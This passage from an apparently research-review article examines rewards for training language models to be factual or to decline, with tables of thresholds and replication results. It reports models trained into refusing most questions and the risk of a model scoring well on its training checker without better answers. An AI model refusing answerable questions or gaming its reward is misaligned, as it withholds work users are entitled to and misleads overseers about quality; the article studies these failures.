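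The labels influence what the model writes. Switching them from unreliable to reliable made answers longer, and the opposite switch made them shorter. Labeling a step reliable when its share of supported claims passed a cutoff of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best balance. Lower cutoffs let more errors through, and higher ones removed useful content.

### Training models to decline

Rewards for short questions can be compared by how confident a model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than declining. The table shows this threshold for three rewards, calculated in the same way as for benchmark penalties. For KnowRL, one of the methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tried to reproduce, the table covers only the part of the reward that depends on the answer.

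| Reward | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

With the last reward, a model could get a perfect score by declining every prompt. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model discourages this, but it worked fairly well. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, so training had not erased the model's knowledge of the answers.

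KnowRL's training was less stable. In the reproduction, models ended up refusing to answer if the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped an initial imitation stage. The published model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its score on that benchmark rises largely because the score excludes refusals.

Caution may also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know". When they tested it without the instruction, it no longer declined any of the unanswerable questions.

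Refusing to answer at all is a crude solution for long answers. In the calibration-aware generation paper, training Qwen3-8B to abstain lowered its average F1@K from 65.6% to 30.2%, though even justified refusals score zero on F1@K.

### Gains under a different evaluator

A model can learn to score well on the checker that supplies its reward without giving better answers, so an independent test is important. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for VeriScore in training and testing, and replaced the small Llama model that judged relevance with GPT-4o. The gains remained, but both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search for evidence in much the same way, so a weakness in the method, such as accepting irrelevant facts, would affect both.

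Chen, Asai and colleagues provide a stronger test because their training judge looks for contradictions in whole answers, while their evaluation uses other models to check whether evidence supports each claim. The large drop in hallucination is therefore unlikely to be only a quirk of the training judge. The model they trained with VeriScore also improved under this evaluation, which suggests that graded rewards can improve accuracy as measured by a different checker.

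Other teams have had less success with both rewards. *Only Say What You Know* retrained models with each and used GPT-5 to evaluate them:

| Model and reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, graded reward | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, all or nothing | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, graded reward | 63.0% | 80.6% |
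| Llama-3.1-8B, all or nothing | 62.6% | 81.0% |

Llama gave more supported claims after training, but neither reward raised precision by anywhere near the more than 20 points that the original papers report. The evaluator may not be the reason for the gap, since the retraining could also have differed from the original training. The researchers who did the retraining also had an interest in showing that their own method was better.

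*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the Meta training with a tenth of the optimization and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. In a comparison of five methods on common tests, 36% of the biographies from the model trained with the Meta reward contained irrelevant claims, even though the reward included the relevance term. The recipe is hard to repeat with so little training, but a longer run might have done better.

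Human checks could help settle whether the gains are real, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did none because of the cost. At FActScore's $4 per biography, checking the original and trained models' answers to all 183 prompts would cost about $1,500.
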